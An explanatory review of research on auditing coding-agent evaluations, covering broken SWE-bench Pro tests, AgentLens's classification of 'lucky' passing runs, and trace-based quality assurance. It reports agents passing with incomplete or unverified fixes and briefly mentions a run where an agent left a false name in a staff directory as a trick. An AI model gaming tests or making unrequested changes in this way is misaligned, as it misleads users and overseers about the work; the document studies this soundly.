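Reading failed runs can expose bad tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, including failed ones, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its advice to use it.

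Some of these tasks had tests that enforced details missing from the instructions, so good solutions failed. Others had tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Models can still pass some broken tasks, since leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks.

Tests seem to reject valid patches less often on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tests in advance. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. But even on this benchmark, the software that reads the test results can make mistakes. In another audit that Wu and colleagues review, correcting that software changed 79 verdicts, though the patches and tests stayed the same.

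### How AgentLens finds lucky passes

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often coding agents succeed through a poor process. They collected runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands agent software. Forty-seven tasks had at least five passing runs, which they considered enough to build a reference. Those tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

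The scoring has four steps:

1. Software labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file counts as exploration at the start, but can count as verification once the agent has edited that file.
2. It merges five passing runs of the same task into a branching map. Runs share a point on the map where they took equivalent actions, such as reading overlapping parts of a file, and branch where they did something different. The map never includes the run that it is used to score.
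3. It compares the run with the map. The comparison covers which actions they have in common, whether the order is similar, and whether the agent moved forward through the phases of work.
4. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A passing run is "ideal" at 70 or above, "solid" from 47 to 70 and "lucky" below 47.

One part of the score, coherence, measures forward movement:

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

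A move is the change from one action to the next. A move from exploration to implementation is forward, and a move from verification back to exploration is backward. Suppose a run has ten moves, of which four are forward, one is backward and five stay in the same phase, with two blind retries. Its coherence is 4/5 × (1 − 2/10), or 0.64.

AgentLens counts a successful run as a lucky pass if its actions differ from those of other successful runs or come in a poor order. It doesn't judge whether the agent's written reasoning is true, so a run can be a lucky pass even if the agent had no mistaken belief.

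By this measure, 229 of the passing runs were ideal, 785 were solid and 122, or 10.7%, were lucky. The rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
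| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model ranks differently on the two measures. GPT-4o moves the most, from last on outcomes to third on process. The process score covers only runs that passed, so a model that seldom succeeds can rank well if its few successful runs are tidy. Easier tasks don't seem to explain GPT-4o's rise, because the order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once.

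### Whether an untidy process matters

Someone who gets a correct patch may reasonably not care how the agent found it. The physics study gives this objection some support, since only two of the 24 hidden errors affected the argument for the answer.

The lucky passes are more mixed. Sahoo and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

| Kind | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent retried or went in circles until something worked |
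| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and never tested it |
| Different but valid | 15 | The agent took a reasonable route that was missing from the map |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent kept looking around without a clear purpose |

The 15 valid runs are false alarms, and excluding them lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%. Redundant steps occurred in 57% of the ideal runs and only 25% of the lucky ones, so a low score isn't a simple measure of wasted effort. The difference is partly because many lucky runs were very short.

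One task, involving the Python library requests, also raises doubts about the data. It accounted for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. Five passing runs of the task scored between 22 and 88. In the highest-scoring run, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and reviewed its changes. But Sahoo and colleagues say two of the low-scoring runs contained no edit to the library's source code. The benchmark's tests are supposed to fail until someone fixes the problem, so a run without an edit shouldn't pass. Either the analysis missed an edit or the test result was unreliable.

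The main harm from brute force and excessive exploration is cost. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and the tests passed at step 43, but it continued for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens. The extra steps matter to a user who pays for the tokens, but they didn't make the patch worse.

The incomplete fixes are the best answer to the objection, which assumes that the result is correct when we only know that it passed. If the tests are weak, a strange process may be a sign that the patch is wrong even though it passed. AgentLens doesn't prove this for the 41 runs, because it infers that a fix is incomplete when the run overlaps little with the map. A more direct study would run stronger tests on lucky, solid and ideal patches and compare how many fail.

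An agent's process also matters when it has effects that outlast the run. Even if the agent in the renamed-account run had started its server, the false name would still have been in the staff directory. In research, the argument is often part of the result, so a correct conclusion is worth less if the AI scientist that reached it ignored contrary evidence. Developers also often train new models on runs that passed, which could teach those models to skip verification. Nearly half of the lucky runs, 57 of 122, included no verification.

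The objection mostly holds when the result is self-contained and good tests cover it. An agent that adds up a timesheet correctly after two false starts has done what the user wanted.

### Turning a trace finding into a test

A reader who finds an unchecked assumption has also found a possible test. In the Django example, the assumption was that every password is text. A developer could turn it into a test as follows:

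1. Choose an input for which the assumption is false, such as a numeric password.
2. Work out from the task's requirements what should happen. Copying whatever the reference fix does could make the test too strict.
3. Run the test on the faulty patch, which should fail, and on a correct one, which should pass.
4. Run it on other correct patches that solve the problem in different ways.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests against many correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. According to Wu and colleagues, the best configuration's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix in 59.3% of tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.2%. The second standard is demanding, since a single mislabelled patch is enough to fail it. Still, the results show that passing on one correct fix is weak evidence that a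 test is reliable.

Reading an agent's reasoning is slow and uncertain, but it can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Developers can then test for that problem in every later run. After reading the renamed-account run, for example, a developer could compare the staff directory before and after each task, and would no longer need a reader to catch that trick. The rules used in *FIRE* to warn agents about recurring mistakes came from failed runs in much the same way.

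Many findings are harder to turn into tests. The model that annotated the 95 failed multi-agent runs judged that tests could have caught the error in 20 of them, and that an independent reader could have caught it in 70. Most of the tasks asked agents to research a question, and it is hard to test an answer without already knowing it. The annotator was itself a model reading logs, so it may have overestimated what readers could catch.

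In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (November 2026), Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, want to make this kind of feedback a regular part of software development. They propose keeping the records of agents' runs and analysing them alongside the specifications, the agents' instructions, the code and the tests. What reviewers learn would go back into the specifications, instructions and checks.

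The main example is an industrial project to translate more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business language, into Java. Agents could query a map of the old code as they worked, and the project compared the behaviour of the two versions. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the agent may have overlooked the relevant code, misunderstood it, or understood it and written the Java incorrectly. A failed comparison doesn't show which of these happened, but the record of the agent's queries and edits could help to identify the cause. Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the agent never retrieved the relevant code, for instance, better instructions for searching the map might help more than another test.

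Nobody can review every decision in a project of that size. Ullrich and colleagues suggest choosing which ones to review by how much harm a decision could do, how much of the system it affects, how weak the evidence for it is, how hard it would be to undo, and how much work it would take to check. They don't yet know how to weigh these factors against each other. They add that an agent's stated confidence can't replace evidence.

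The paper is a proposal for a workshop and reports no test of the idea. Its authors acknowledge that a sequence of events in a log can suggest a cause without proving it, and that the agent's own explanation may be inaccurate. Knowing why an agent made a decision also doesn't settle whether the resulting software is acceptable, so independent tests and expert judgement may still be necessary. Changing the instructions could fix one problem and create another. The authors propose comparing the method with ordinary reviews of specifications, code, tests and logs to find out whether the extra records are worth the effort.
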